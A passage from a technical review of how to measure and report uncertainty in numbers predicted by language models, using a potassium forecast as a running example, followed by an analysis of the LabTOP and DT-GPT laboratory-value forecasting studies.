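| Weights and enough past results to learn the tails | Quantile heads or decoding-based regression | Chosen quantiles or a full distribution | Needs retraining when the patients or the model change |

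## Checking and reporting the uncertainty of a predicted number

A range around a predicted potassium level can be misleading if the decoding settings distorted the model's probabilities or if those probabilities were wrong to begin with.

Greedy decoding doesn't change the model's probabilities, but its output doesn't include them. A user who ran it a hundred times on the patient in the potassium example should get 5.2 every time, even though the model gives a probability of 0.55 to results of 4.0 or lower. If a few runs returned 3.9, the cause would be rounding on the server, not the patient's condition.

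Sampling at a low temperature artificially narrows the range of the draws. If a model picks a number in one step from a bell-shaped distribution, a temperature of $T$ multiplies the standard deviation of the draws by $\sqrt{T}$. Even if the model's own distribution is perfect, a nominal 90 per cent interval then contains only 76 per cent of results at a temperature of 0.5, and 59 per cent at 0.25.

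The effect is less regular when a number takes several tokens. For the potassium patient, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of a first digit of 5 from 0.45 to 0.53 and lowers that of a 4 from 0.15 to 0.06. The interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile stays at 3.8 to 5.4, but the probability of a result above 5.0 rises from 0.38 to 0.45.

Truncation cuts off the tails of the distribution. If top-p sampling keeps the central 90 per cent of a bell-shaped distribution, a 90 per cent interval from the remaining draws covers only 81 per cent of results. Truncation can also remove values from the middle. In the potassium example, a top-p threshold of 0.8 removes 5.5, but it also removes the median, 4.0, because 4 is the least probable first digit. Sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation shows the model's own uncertainty.

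### Stated, sampled and calculated intervals

An interval can come from the model's words, from repeated draws or from token probabilities.

The user can get a stated interval by asking the model for a lower and an upper limit. This takes one request and works with any model. However, the model generates the limits as text, and they may not match the distribution of its sampled predictions.

A sampled interval runs between two quantiles of repeated draws. If the model's distribution is right, the range from the smallest to the largest of 19 draws is a 90 per cent interval, because the true result behaves like a twentieth draw. It is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and it falls outside the range only if it comes first or last. By the same argument, the range of 10 draws gives an interval of about 82 per cent.

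Calculating an interval requires the probabilities of all plausible values. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) warns that commercial interfaces give token probabilities only along the sequence the model wrote, while the uncertainty of the answer depends on every sequence it could have written.

A single interval also hides gaps. The potassium interval of 3.8 to 5.4 includes everything from 4.1 to 4.9, where the model assigns no probability. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tests intervals around the scores that language models give to texts, still argues for continuous ranges, on the grounds that a set containing only the lowest and highest scores is hard to interpret and that medical experts and patients would find a range more intuitive. That is reasonable for a rating scale, but two separate ranges describe the potassium patient better.

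### Coverage and quantile calibration

To measure coverage, a hospital makes intervals for past patients, using only what each patient's record contained before the result, and calculates the percentage of intervals that contain the actual result. If the true coverage is 90 per cent, the measured coverage has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 patients and about 1 point with 1,000.

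Coverage doesn't show whether the missed results fall above or below their intervals. A set of 90 per cent intervals could miss 10 per cent of results, all of them above the interval, and still have perfect coverage. On a ward that watches for raised potassium, misses on the high side matter most.

Quantile calibration can reveal whether predictions are too low or too narrow. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a benchmark of numerical estimates by language models, requires the true value to fall into each predicted quantile with the right long-run frequency. About 5 per cent of results should lie below the predicted 5th percentile, half below the median and 95 per cent below the 95th percentile. If 2 per cent lie below the 5th and 16 per cent above the 95th, the predictions are too low. If 10 per cent lie below the 5th and 10 per cent above the 95th, they are too narrow. Rounding complicates the count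 slightly, because a result can equal the quantile. For example, the probability of a potassium result at or below the median of 4.0 is 0.55, so even a perfect model would have slightly more than half of results at or below the median.

A model can pass all these tests and still be useless. If it predicted the hospital's overall distribution of potassium results for every patient, its quantiles would be calibrated, but they wouldn't distinguish one patient from another.

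### Scores for intervals and distributions

A proper score is one that a forecaster can expect to do best on by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. It penalises wide intervals as well as misses. For a $1-\alpha$ interval from $l$ to $u$ and a true result $y$, the Winkler interval score is

$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\ y - u,\ 0)$$

A lower score is better. For a 90 per cent interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each unit by which the interval misses the result adds 20 times as much to the score as a unit of width. If the potassium distribution is right, the interval from 3.8 to 5.4 has an expected score of 1.7, which is its width of 1.6 plus 0.1 for the 5 per cent chance of a result of 5.5. The zero-width interval from repeated greedy decoding has an expected score of about 15.5.

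The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, measures the whole distribution. If $F(x)$ is the predicted probability of a result at or below $x$,

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x \ge y]$ is 0 below the true result and 1 from there upwards. A perfect prediction would have the same step at $y$, so the score adds up the squared distance from that step. Suppose the potassium result is 5.2. Between 4.0 and 5.0, $F$ is 0.55 where it should be 0, which contributes $0.55^2 \times 1.0 = 0.30$. The rest of the scale contributes another 0.11, for a total of 0.41 mmol/L.

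For a single reported number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a greedy answer and a full distribution can be compared in the same units. If the potassium distribution is right, the expected score is 0.36 for the distribution, 0.61 for the median alone and 0.77 for the greedy answer. *OpenEstimate* also divides each model's score by that of a statistical baseline built from a small sample of real data. A hospital could divide by the score of a simple forecast, such as the spread of changes from the last measured potassium, to see whether the language model does better.

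### Averaging entropy over the digits

The entropy of the token probabilities measures uncertainty with less computation. For probabilities $p_v$, it is $-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Im and colleagues propose averaging the entropy over the tokens of a predicted laboratory value and ordering a confirmatory test only when the average is high.

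The average token entropy can rank predictions in the wrong order. Suppose a model spreads a potassium prediction evenly over 4.0 to 4.9. The first digit and the decimal point are certain, and the last digit has an entropy of $\ln 10 = 2.30$, so the average over three tokens is 0.77. Suppose instead that it gives 3.0 and 6.0 probability one half each. The first digit has an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ and the other tokens have none, so the average is only 0.23. But the standard deviation is 0.29 mmol/L in the first case and 1.5 mmol/L in the second. Ordering a test whenever the average exceeds 0.5 would mean testing the patient whose potassium is almost certainly normal and skipping the one who may have a dangerous level.

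Entropy doesn't measure how far apart the values are. An even split between 4.0 and 4.1 has the same average entropy, 0.23, as an even split between 3.0 and 6.0.

The average also depends on which number the model writes. In the original potassium example, it is 0.93 if the model writes 5.2, 0.56 if it writes 3.9 and 0.34 if it writes 4.0, although the patient and the distribution are the same. Predictable tokens also lower the average, so a threshold set for potassium would not suit sodium or a model with a different tokeniser.

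Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) show in *Decoding Uncertainty* that the decoding method matters for text as well. They measured how well average token entropy ranked a model's outputs from best to worst, on a scale where 100 is the ideal order. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average score across question answering, summarization, translation and coding was 22 with greedy decoding and 4 with beam search. All the models tested were small.

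Weighting each digit's entropy by its place value corrects the first example. With a weight of 1 for the units and 0.1 for the tenths, the even spread from 4.0 to 4.9 scores 0.23 and the split between 3.0 and 6.0 scores 0.69. But an even split between 3.9 and 4.0 also scores 0.69, because they differ in the first digit.

Replacing entropy with the variance of each digit doesn't fix this unless the calculation includes how the digits vary together. If 3.9 and 4.0 are equally likely, the units contribute a variance of 0.25 and the tenths 0.2025. The digits move in opposite directions, which subtracts 0.45 and leaves the correct variance of 0.0025. It is simpler to measure the spread of whole values in mmol/L, as a standard deviation or the width of an interval. Either can be calculated directly from repeated draws or a list of candidate probabilities.

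Training can also change digit entropy without changing the information the model has about the patient. In *DEL*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) compare training objectives for numbers. One adds a penalty for the expected distance between the predicted digit and the correct one, which they find can make the digit probabilities too sharp. Another trains towards a smooth target around the correct digit, which can make them too flat. Their own objective concentrates probability on the correct digit, because they consider determinacy essential for numbers. This suits the mathematics problems they tested, which have one right answer, but when predicting tomorrow's potassium it could remove uncertainty that a clinician needs to see.

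### How often stated intervals contain the answer

Language models usually state intervals that are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident* with FermiEval, a set of estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is an exponent of ten, so 13 means ten trillion. Small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave intervals at several confidence levels for 500 test questions. On average, the 99 per cent intervals contained the answer about 65 per cent of the time.

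For GPT-4o-mini, both coverage and the interval score depend on the method. For the calculated intervals, the researchers added up the probabilities of the most likely answers until the total reached the target, then took the range from the lowest to the highest of those answers. The last column shows results for the stated intervals after conformal prediction, which corrects them using past errors.

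| Target | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated | Score, token probabilities | Score, stated and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The coverage of the model's stated intervals hardly changed when the researchers asked for a higher confidence level. Intervals based on token probabilities had much better coverage, but at the 90 per cent level their interval score was worse because the penalty for extra width outweighed the gain in coverage.

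Epstein and colleagues suggest an explanation they call a perception tunnel. On each request, the model behaves as though one slice of its distribution, with a fixed share $\beta$ of the total probability, were the whole distribution. An interval with a stated coverage of $1-\alpha$ then has an actual coverage of $(1-\alpha)\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.65, the actual coverage would be 59, 62 and 64 per cent at the three levels in the table, close to the measured figures.

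The theory also implies a remedy. If the slice moves at random between requests, a user can ask for a 90 per cent interval many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper ones. Averaging the limits would not work, because the result would be about as narrow as a typical single answer. The researchers prove that their method finds the right quantiles if the tunnel exists, but they only assume that it does.

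Larger and newer models do better, but their intervals still contain the true value less often than they should. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90 per cent intervals on 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the size of a silver shortage. The models could search a collection of news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the true value most often, at 79.1 per cent, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4 and GPT-5.4 at 75.3, while DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the shortfall may keep shrinking.

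In that study, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75 to 68 per cent when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65 to 73 per cent, but GPT-5.1 did best with a medium amount. Most models covered more than 80 per cent of answers between 1 and 10, where potassium values fall, and less than 65 per cent of answers above 100,000. Forecasting a news event differs from forecasting a blood test, so a hospital would have to measure coverage on its own patients.

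Even a wide interval can miss the true value if it is in the wrong place. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to predict how well algorithms would perform. The predicted ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true confidence intervals, yet the median model's ranges contained only 13.9 per cent of the true values. Random guessing achieved 36.5 per cent, which was better than seven of the eight models.

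### How post-training concentrates probability

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and answer correctly. Several studies have found that this step, called post-training, makes a model's probabilities less reliable.

Theory gives good reason to expect base models to be calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that gives its answers a probability of 70 per cent when only 60 per cent are right. Lowering that probability would reduce the training loss, and a well-trained model should already have made such an easy improvement. This argument applies to whole answers only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by sampling answers at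 a temperature of 1 and grouping those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Written reasoning broke the calibration, as did reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards.

Rewards for correct answers encourage certainty. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for predicting a potassium result exactly and 0 otherwise. If it writes value $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and the true probability is $P(y)$, its expected reward is

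$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,P(y)$$

Like exact-match loss, this reward favours the most probable value. For the potassium patient, a model fully optimized for this reward would write 3.9 every time, so a hundred samples would be no more informative than one greedy answer.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also criticizes rewarding only correct answers, because this gives the model an incentive to guess when it is uncertain. It describes an alternative that makes the model state a confidence with each answer and rewards both correctness and calibration. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that training on correctness alone leaves models far too confident in wrong answers. They separate the accuracy and calibration objectives because, according to their analysis, the two require conflicting changes to the model's weights.

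Post-training can worsen a model's calibration and make its sampled answers less varied. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models with their base versions. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on average but calibration error by 13.1 per cent. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten sampled answers to the same question fell into an average of 9.3 distinct groups for the base version of a Qwen model and 3.6 for the tuned version.

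The effect is especially clear with numbers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probabilities that models gave to each whole number when asked for a random one. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model's distribution was further from uniform. When asked for a number from 1 to 30 and made to begin its reply with the word "Answer", one tuned Gemma model gave practically all its probability to 17. The decoding settings contributed little to the distance from uniform, which runs from 0 to nearly 1. A top-p threshold of 0.95 increased it by a median of only 0.035.

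The result shows that a model can produce a narrow distribution without strong evidence, although picking a random number is a different task from predicting a blood test.

### Describing a distribution instead of sampling it

A model may be able to describe a distribution that it can't sample from. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, prompted GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It returned A in all 200 calls. When they asked for the distribution in one call, it returned 0.7 and 0.3.

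The test with real survey questions is more informative, because a model can easily repeat numbers given in its prompt. It compared two ways to predict the distribution of public opinion on 100 questions. Asking the model directly for the distribution was more accurate, with a total variation distance of 0.22 from the real survey, compared with 0.46 for sampling answers from 100 simulated respondents. Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions match.

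A hospital could likewise ask the model for the probability of each potassium range instead of sampling values, but it would need to check those probabilities too. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that models mostly state one of a few high confidence scores, and that for instruction-tuned models these scores had no relation to accuracy. However, they asked models how likely their own answers were to be right, whereas Jang and colleagues asked how other people's answers would be distributed.

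Müller and colleagues also tested agreement between samples. They collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models, extracted the final answers and measured how often each answer appeared in ten attempts. This frequency was well calibrated, even after long reasoning. Token probabilities were poorly calibrated, and many instruction-tuned models gave nearly all the probability to one option whether or not it was right. Reasoning models differed by company. The probabilities from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed spread across the options, while those from OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral concentrated early on one.

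This seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that post-training and written reasoning broke calibration. The results may differ partly because of how calibration was measured. Müller and colleagues used the correlation between confidence and accuracy as one of their main comparisons, and that correlation can be perfect even if answers with 90 per cent agreement are right only 70 per cent of the time. Both studies used questions with one correct answer. For a laboratory value, exact agreement between samples means little, and the coverage of an interval is a better test.

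### Fitting a temperature

If a model is too confident, the simplest repair is to raise the temperature by an amount learned from cases with known results. Temperature scaling chooses the single value $\tau$ that gives those results the highest probability:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau > 0}\ -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\tau(y_i)$$

where $P_\tau(y_i)$ is the probability of the true result for case $i$ at temperature $\tau$. The cases must be separate from both the training data and the final test.

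*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) compared a single fitted temperature with fixed temperatures and more flexible methods, on question answering with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The single fitted temperature worked best. A method that learned a separate temperature for each position tended to fit unimportant filler words.

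When a model predicts numbers, a developer may prefer to choose the temperature by interval score. Epstein and colleagues outline a procedure that draws samples at several temperatures from 0.2 to 1.5 and picks the temperature with the lowest sum of the interval score and a penalty for coverage below the target. They didn't run it because of the cost of sampling.

A fitted temperature can correct a distribution that is uniformly too narrow, but not one centred on the wrong value. The temperature needed can also be very high. If the distribution is bell-shaped and the model chooses the number as a single token, doubling the standard deviation takes a temperature of 4. In the potassium example, that temperature would raise the probability of a first digit of 9 from one in 10,000 to about 4 per cent, which would put implausible values above 9 into the range. Jang and colleagues found that the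 scores of the two leading answers were sometimes so far apart that restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allowed a maximum of 2.

The right temperature for one task may be wrong for another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this as the method's main drawback and propose training the model itself to be less certain. A hospital that fits a temperature on potassium predictions should therefore not assume that the same temperature suits creatinine.

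### A worked conformal interval

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set the width of an interval, and it works with any prediction method, including greedy decoding. *Are you sure?* (2026) describes the usual version, which sets some cases aside for calibration and measures the absolute error on each.

Suppose a hospital has greedy potassium predictions for 19 earlier patients, and the absolute errors in mmol/L, from smallest to largest, are 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3. For a 90 per cent interval, the rule is to take the error at position

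$$k = \lceil 0.9 \times (n+1) \rceil = 18$$

where the brackets mean rounding up and $n$ is 19. The 18th error is 0.9, so a new greedy prediction of 5.2 gets an interval from 4.3 to 6.1.

The rule works if the new patient is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that no ordering of the 20 patients is more likely than another. When the errors are ranked by size, the new error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th error. This holds even if the model isn't calibrated and the errors don't follow a bell curve.

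The method guarantees 90 per cent coverage on average over patients, not for each one. For the potassium patient, the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to a result between 3.8 and 4.0, which is entirely outside the interval from 4.3 to 6.1. All the intervals have the same width, so coverage may be poor for patients with two likely outcomes, while easy cases get intervals that are too wide.

A better version starts from an interval that already varies between patients. Epstein and colleagues use this one, from a 2019 paper by Romano, Patterson and Candès. For each earlier patient with an interval from $L$ to $U$ and a result $y$, the error is

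$$s = \max(L - y,\ y - U)$$

which is positive when the result falls outside the interval and negative when it falls inside. If the 18th of 19 such errors is 0.3, the potassium patient's interval of 3.8 to 5.4 becomes 3.5 to 5.7, which contains both groups of values. If the 18th error is negative, the original intervals were too wide and the correction shrinks them. In FermiEval, this brought all the models' coverage close to the target.

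A 90 per cent interval requires at least 9 calibration patients, and a 99 per cent interval at least 99. Larger calibration sets are better because they make coverage more consistent. The long-run coverage of 90 per cent intervals depends on which patients are in the set, and its standard deviation around 90 is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 patients and about 1 point with 999.

### When past patients are a poor guide

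Good average coverage can hide poor coverage for a group. If coverage is 93 per cent for nine tenths of a hospital's patients and 63 per cent for the rest, the average is still 90 per cent. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) reports an example from a forecasting model that is not a language model. The model's 95 per cent intervals contained every observation in 57 per cent of populations, but fewer than 80 per cent of observations in 6 per cent of populations. A hospital can measure coverage separately for groups such as dialysis patients, and calibrate the intervals for each group if it has enough cases.

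The guarantee also fails when the new patients differ from the old ones, for example after a change in treatment or laboratory equipment. *TEMPER* (2026), which forecasts time series without a language model, calibrated its intervals on earlier periods and tested them on later ones. The original 90 per cent intervals covered 54.2 per cent of 24 test values. Conformal prediction with absolute errors raised this to 83.3 per cent, and a version that scaled the correction to each interval's width raised it to 95.8 per cent. Doubling the width of every interval gave 91.7 per cent and the best interval score. With only 24 values, 83.3 and 91.7 per cent differ by two cases, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

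Like a change of patients, a change to the model, prompt or temperature means that the old errors no longer describe the new predictions. A hospital that uses a model through a commercial API should therefore recalibrate with every new version and keep measuring coverage between versions.

### What to state with the number

A report should give a predicted value with its unit, the time it refers to and the name of the summary, such as median or mean. It should give the interval's intended and measured coverage, along with the number of patients in the test, where they came from and when. For example, a reader can judge whether to believe a prediction of "90 per cent interval, 3.5 to 5.7 mmol/L" if the report adds that intervals made this way contained 89 per cent of results for 1,000 patients on these wards last spring.

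The technical record should include whether the model wrote the interval itself or whether it was calculated from samples or token probabilities. For samples, it should include the number of draws, the temperature, any truncation, the number of unusable answers and whether the model reasoned separately for each draw. It should also include the exact model version and a description of any fitted temperature or conformal correction, including the cases used to fit it.

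A report should give the intervals' coverage, their average width and a proper score, along with the same figures for a simple forecast based on the last measured value. It should also give the coverage for each important group, the share of results above the intervals and the share below them. If the distribution has two separate peaks, the record should give the range around each peak and the probability of that range.

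## Predicting laboratory values from patient records

Researchers have tried greedy decoding, averaging and direct numeric prediction on hospital records. LabTOP, the intensive-care model introduced at the start, decodes greedily, while DT-GPT, a larger language model, averages 30 sampled forecasts. Both studies score predictions mainly by absolute error, for which the median is the best prediction, but neither model outputs a median.

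### How LabTOP predicts a result

LabTOP takes an intensive-care stay as input in the form of one long text. Im and colleagues write each event as its type, a description in words, a value and a unit. A creatinine result becomes "labevent creatinine 1 . 2 3 mg/dL", with a separate token for each digit. Four more tokens encode the day of the stay, the weekday, the hour and the ten-minute interval.

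To predict a result, the model receives the patient's age, sex and race and the events before a given time, followed by that time and the name of the test. It then writes digits until it produces an end marker. The input leaves out other results from the same moment because they could reveal the answer. Haematocrit, for example, closely tracks haemoglobin. The model takes the most probable token at each step because the aim is an accurate value, not a simulation.

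The training loss covers only the digits of laboratory results, their units and the end marker. The input also includes drugs, fluids and procedures, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In a version that represented events by codes instead of words, restricting the loss reduced the error from 0.106 to 0.098 on the scale described below.

Im and colleagues trained and tested the model separately on three collections of intensive-care records: MIMIC-IV from a hospital in Boston, eICU from hospitals across the United States, and HiRID from Bern in Switzerland. They kept the most common laboratory tests, between 27 and 44 in each collection, and set aside a tenth of the patients for the final evaluation.

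The main measure divides each test's mean absolute error by the distance between its 1st and 99th percentiles, which puts tests with different units on one scale. The second measure, in brackets in the table, is the symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the average of the predicted and true values.

| Method | MIMIC-IV | eICU | HiRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabTOP | 0.064 (14.8%) | 0.080 (16.0%) | 0.083 (16.8%) |
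| Repeating the last value | 0.090 (17.6%) | 0.102 (18.3%) | 0.101 (16.0%) |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.083 (20.4%) | 0.475 (45.9%) | 0.100 (17.2%) |
| GPT-4o, without further training | 0.195 (19.7%) | 0.230 (21.2%) | 0.165 (21.2%) |

LabTOP's normalised error was 18 to 29 per cent lower than the error from repeating the last value. In HiRID, however, repeating the last value had the lower percentage error. The paper's text gives normalised error as the exception in HiRID, but its results table shows that it is percentage error.

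The researchers point out that HiRID patients had tests more often, every 12.9 hours on average, compared with 15.8 in MIMIC-IV and 19.8 in eICU, so the last value was more recent. The amount of training data may also matter. HiRID had about 3.8 million laboratory results for training, roughly a quarter as many as each of the other two datasets. LabTOP's percentage error for platelets was 40 per cent in HiRID, compared with 17 in MIMIC-IV and 19 in eICU.

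In MIMIC-IV and eICU, GPT-4o had about twice the normalised error of a baseline that repeats the last value, but its percentage error was only slightly higher. A few absurd predictions could produce this pattern, because the symmetric percentage error is capped at 200 per cent per prediction. Im and colleagues found such predictions from two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, including an arterial pH of 135 when the true value was 7.2. All three general-purpose models date from 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to current models.

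### Where LabTOP helps most

In MIMIC-IV, LabTOP's normalised error was 25 per cent lower than that of repeating the last value when the last test was less than 24 hours old, and 33 per cent lower when it was older. Both methods had lower errors in each of these groups than in the main results, probably because the main results also include the first test of each kind in a stay. Those tests have no last value to repeat, so the baseline uses the average from the training data. Part of LabTOP's overall advantage therefore probably comes from these first tests.

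LabTOP's advantage over repeating the last value was smaller for abnormal results, which are the ones clinicians most need to foresee. It reduced the normalised error by 37 per cent for results in the normal range, but by only 19 per cent for abnormal ones. For abnormal results, the two methods had almost the same percentage error, at 17.6 per cent for LabTOP and 17.8 per cent for repeating the last value.

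The researchers also changed parts of the design one at a time. Replacing the clock times with the number of minutes since the previous event doubled the normalised error to 0.134. They suggest that clock times help because meals and blood tests follow the hospital's daily routine. Doubling the number of parameters from 53 million to 110 million made almost no difference.

### Would a median have been better?

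Normalised error is absolute error divided by a constant, so the median is still the best value to report for each patient. In the potassium example, the median also has a lower expected symmetric percentage error than the greedy answer, at 13 per cent compared with 17 per cent.

The paper's appendix breaks LabTOP's errors down by laboratory test and by model size, among other things, but it doesn't compare greedy decoding with the median of several samples from the same model. That comparison would take little compute, because LabTOP is small and each result is only a few tokens long. The code is public, so a researcher could draw 15 values for each test and take the median.

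Using the median instead of greedy decoding would probably improve predictions only modestly for most tests. When a recent result is available, the distribution is likely to have a single narrow peak, where the mode and median nearly agree. The median should help more when the distribution is lopsided or has two peaks, or when a digit boundary causes greedy decoding to choose a poor value. These cases may be more common among abnormal results and after long gaps between tests, but the study doesn't measure this.

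One experiment in the paper comes close to comparing decoding methods. Im and colleagues replaced the digits with 5, 10 or 20 bins based on quantiles. They then predicted a number by averaging the bins' mean training values, weighted by each bin's probability. The normalised error was 0.077 with 5 bins, 0.072 with 10 and 0.067 with 20, compared with 0.064 for digits. They suggest that digits work best because digits preserve the exact value.

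The binned models and the digit model differ not only in how they represent numbers but also in what they report, which is a mean for the binned models and a greedy answer for the digit model. The mean is the wrong summary for absolute error when a distribution is lopsided, as it often is for liver enzymes or C-reactive protein, so the binned models may have done worse partly for that reason. Greedy decoding also has a disadvantage under this measure, so the effect of the representation alone could be larger or smaller than 0.003. Reporting the median for both would isolate that effect.

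The error was also still falling at 20 bins, so more bins might have closed the gap. However, extra bins add parameters to the output layer and may require longer training, according to *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026), which describes another model of health records.

### DT-GPT and the average of thirty forecasts

DT-GPT makes longer forecasts. In *Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins*, Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues (2025) built it by further training BioMistral, a medical language model with 7 billion parameters, on patient histories in text form. For people with lung cancer, DT-GPT predicted six laboratory values weekly for up to 13 weeks after a treatment started. For intensive-care patients, it predicted magnesium, breathing rate and oxygen saturation hourly for a day. It also predicted cognitive scores for people with Alzheimer's disease.

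The model generated 30 trajectories for each patient, and the researchers averaged them at each time point. If the model's distribution is correct, the expected squared error of this average is within about 3 per cent of the minimum, according to the earlier formula for averaging draws, so more draws would reduce it only slightly.

The table shows the laboratory values. Each error is the mean absolute error divided by the standard deviation of that test. LightGBM, like XGBoost, combines many small decision trees.

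| Test | Repeating the last value | LightGBM | DT-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 0.698 | 0.453 | 0.439 |
| Leukocytes (white blood cells) | 0.969 | 0.727 | 0.687 |
| Lymphocytes | 0.569 | 0.456 | 0.434 |
| Lymphocytes as a share of leukocytes | 0.731 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Neutrophils | 0.974 | 0.734 | 0.701 |
| Lactate dehydrogenase | 0.433 | 0.425 | 0.418 |
| Magnesium (intensive care) | 0.681 | 0.520 | 0.505 |

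DT-GPT's average error was 3.4 per cent lower than LightGBM's for lung cancer and 1.3 per cent lower for intensive care. These improvements are statistically significant but small for a model with 7 billion parameters that needs 30 runs per patient. For most tests, both methods were far better than repeating the last value, as we would expect when chemotherapy changes blood counts over several weeks, but for lactate dehydrogenase, repeating the last value was almost as good.

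DT-GPT's main practical advantage over LightGBM may be flexibility. Without further training, DT-GPT predicted 69 other variables from the lung cancer records, and it did better on 13 of them than LightGBM models trained separately for each variable. Most of the 13 were closely related to the six tests in DT-GPT's training, such as another way of counting neutrophils.

DT-GPT's errors are much larger than LabTOP's partly because they are reported on a different scale. In a bell-shaped distribution, the 1st and 99th percentiles are 4.65 standard deviations apart, so LabTOP's error of 0.064 in MIMIC-IV would be about 0.30 on DT-GPT's scale. DT-GPT's average error for lung cancer is 0.55, and its longer forecasts could account for much of the remaining difference.

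### Picking the best trajectory

Makarov and colleagues also calculated the error for lung cancer if they could pick the most accurate trajectory for each patient. It was 0.40, 26 per cent lower than the error of the average. They call this a theoretical bound and suggest that a second language model or a human expert might choose the most realistic trajectory.

The 26 per cent figure is a poor estimate of what better selection could achieve, because picking the best trajectory requires knowing the true results. Suppose the potassium distribution from the earlier example is exactly right. At least one of 30 draws will match the true result 95 per cent of the time, so picking the best draw in hindsight would nearly eliminate the error. But without more information about the patient, no way of choosing among the draws can have a lower expected absolute error than always reporting the median,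 4.0.

Choosing the best of 30 predictions in hindsight helps less with a whole trajectory than with a single number, because a trajectory contains many values and even the best one will be wrong somewhere. A doctor who knows something missing from the record might choose well, but a second language model with the same record would have to make better use of it than the first. Taking the median at each time point is simpler and suits the absolute error that the researchers measured.

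### What averaging hides

Averages can flatten short-lived changes. Suppose half of a patient's trajectories show neutrophils falling from 4 to 1 in week two and recovering by week three, and the other half show the same fall a week later. The average is 2.5 in both weeks, a mild dip that appears in none of the trajectories. A doctor who worries about infection when neutrophils fall below 1.5 would see no cause for concern in the average, although every trajectory goes below that level. In a related result, Makarov and colleagues observed that large errors often occurred for patients whose trajectories differed widely, and that the average missed important changes.

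DT-GPT's most striking failure in the study was in detecting haemoglobin below 7.5 g/dL, a level the researchers associate with bleeding. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher risk score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DT-GPT's AUC was 0.506 for this event, compared with 0.793 for haemoglobin below the normal range, which is much more common.

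Makarov and colleagues suggest that the AUC was only 0.506 because low results were rare, with 1.2 per cent below 7.5. Rare events are harder to learn, but the way they calculated the AUC may also have contributed. According to their methods, they labelled each averaged forecast as low or not low and compared these labels with the real ones. With yes-or-no labels, the AUC is the average of the share of low results detected and the share of other results correctly labelled as not low. An AUC of 0.506 therefore means that, if false alarms were rare, the forecasts detected only one or two in every hundred low results.

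An average rarely crosses an extreme threshold. If 6 of 30 trajectories have a haemoglobin of 7.0 and the other 24 have 9.5, the average is 9.0, which counts as "not low". But the predicted chance of a dangerous result is 20 per cent, about 17 times the usual rate.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose haemoglobin results and forecast errors follow bell curves, and each forecast is the true average of the patient's possible results, with DT-GPT's error of 0.439 standard deviations. At a cut-off that 1.2 per cent of real results fall below, only about 0.35 per cent of forecasts would fall below it. Labelling patients as low when their forecast is below the cut-off would detect about a fifth of the low results and give an AUC of about 0.60. Ranking patients by the same forecasts, without a cut-off, would give an AUC of about 0.97.

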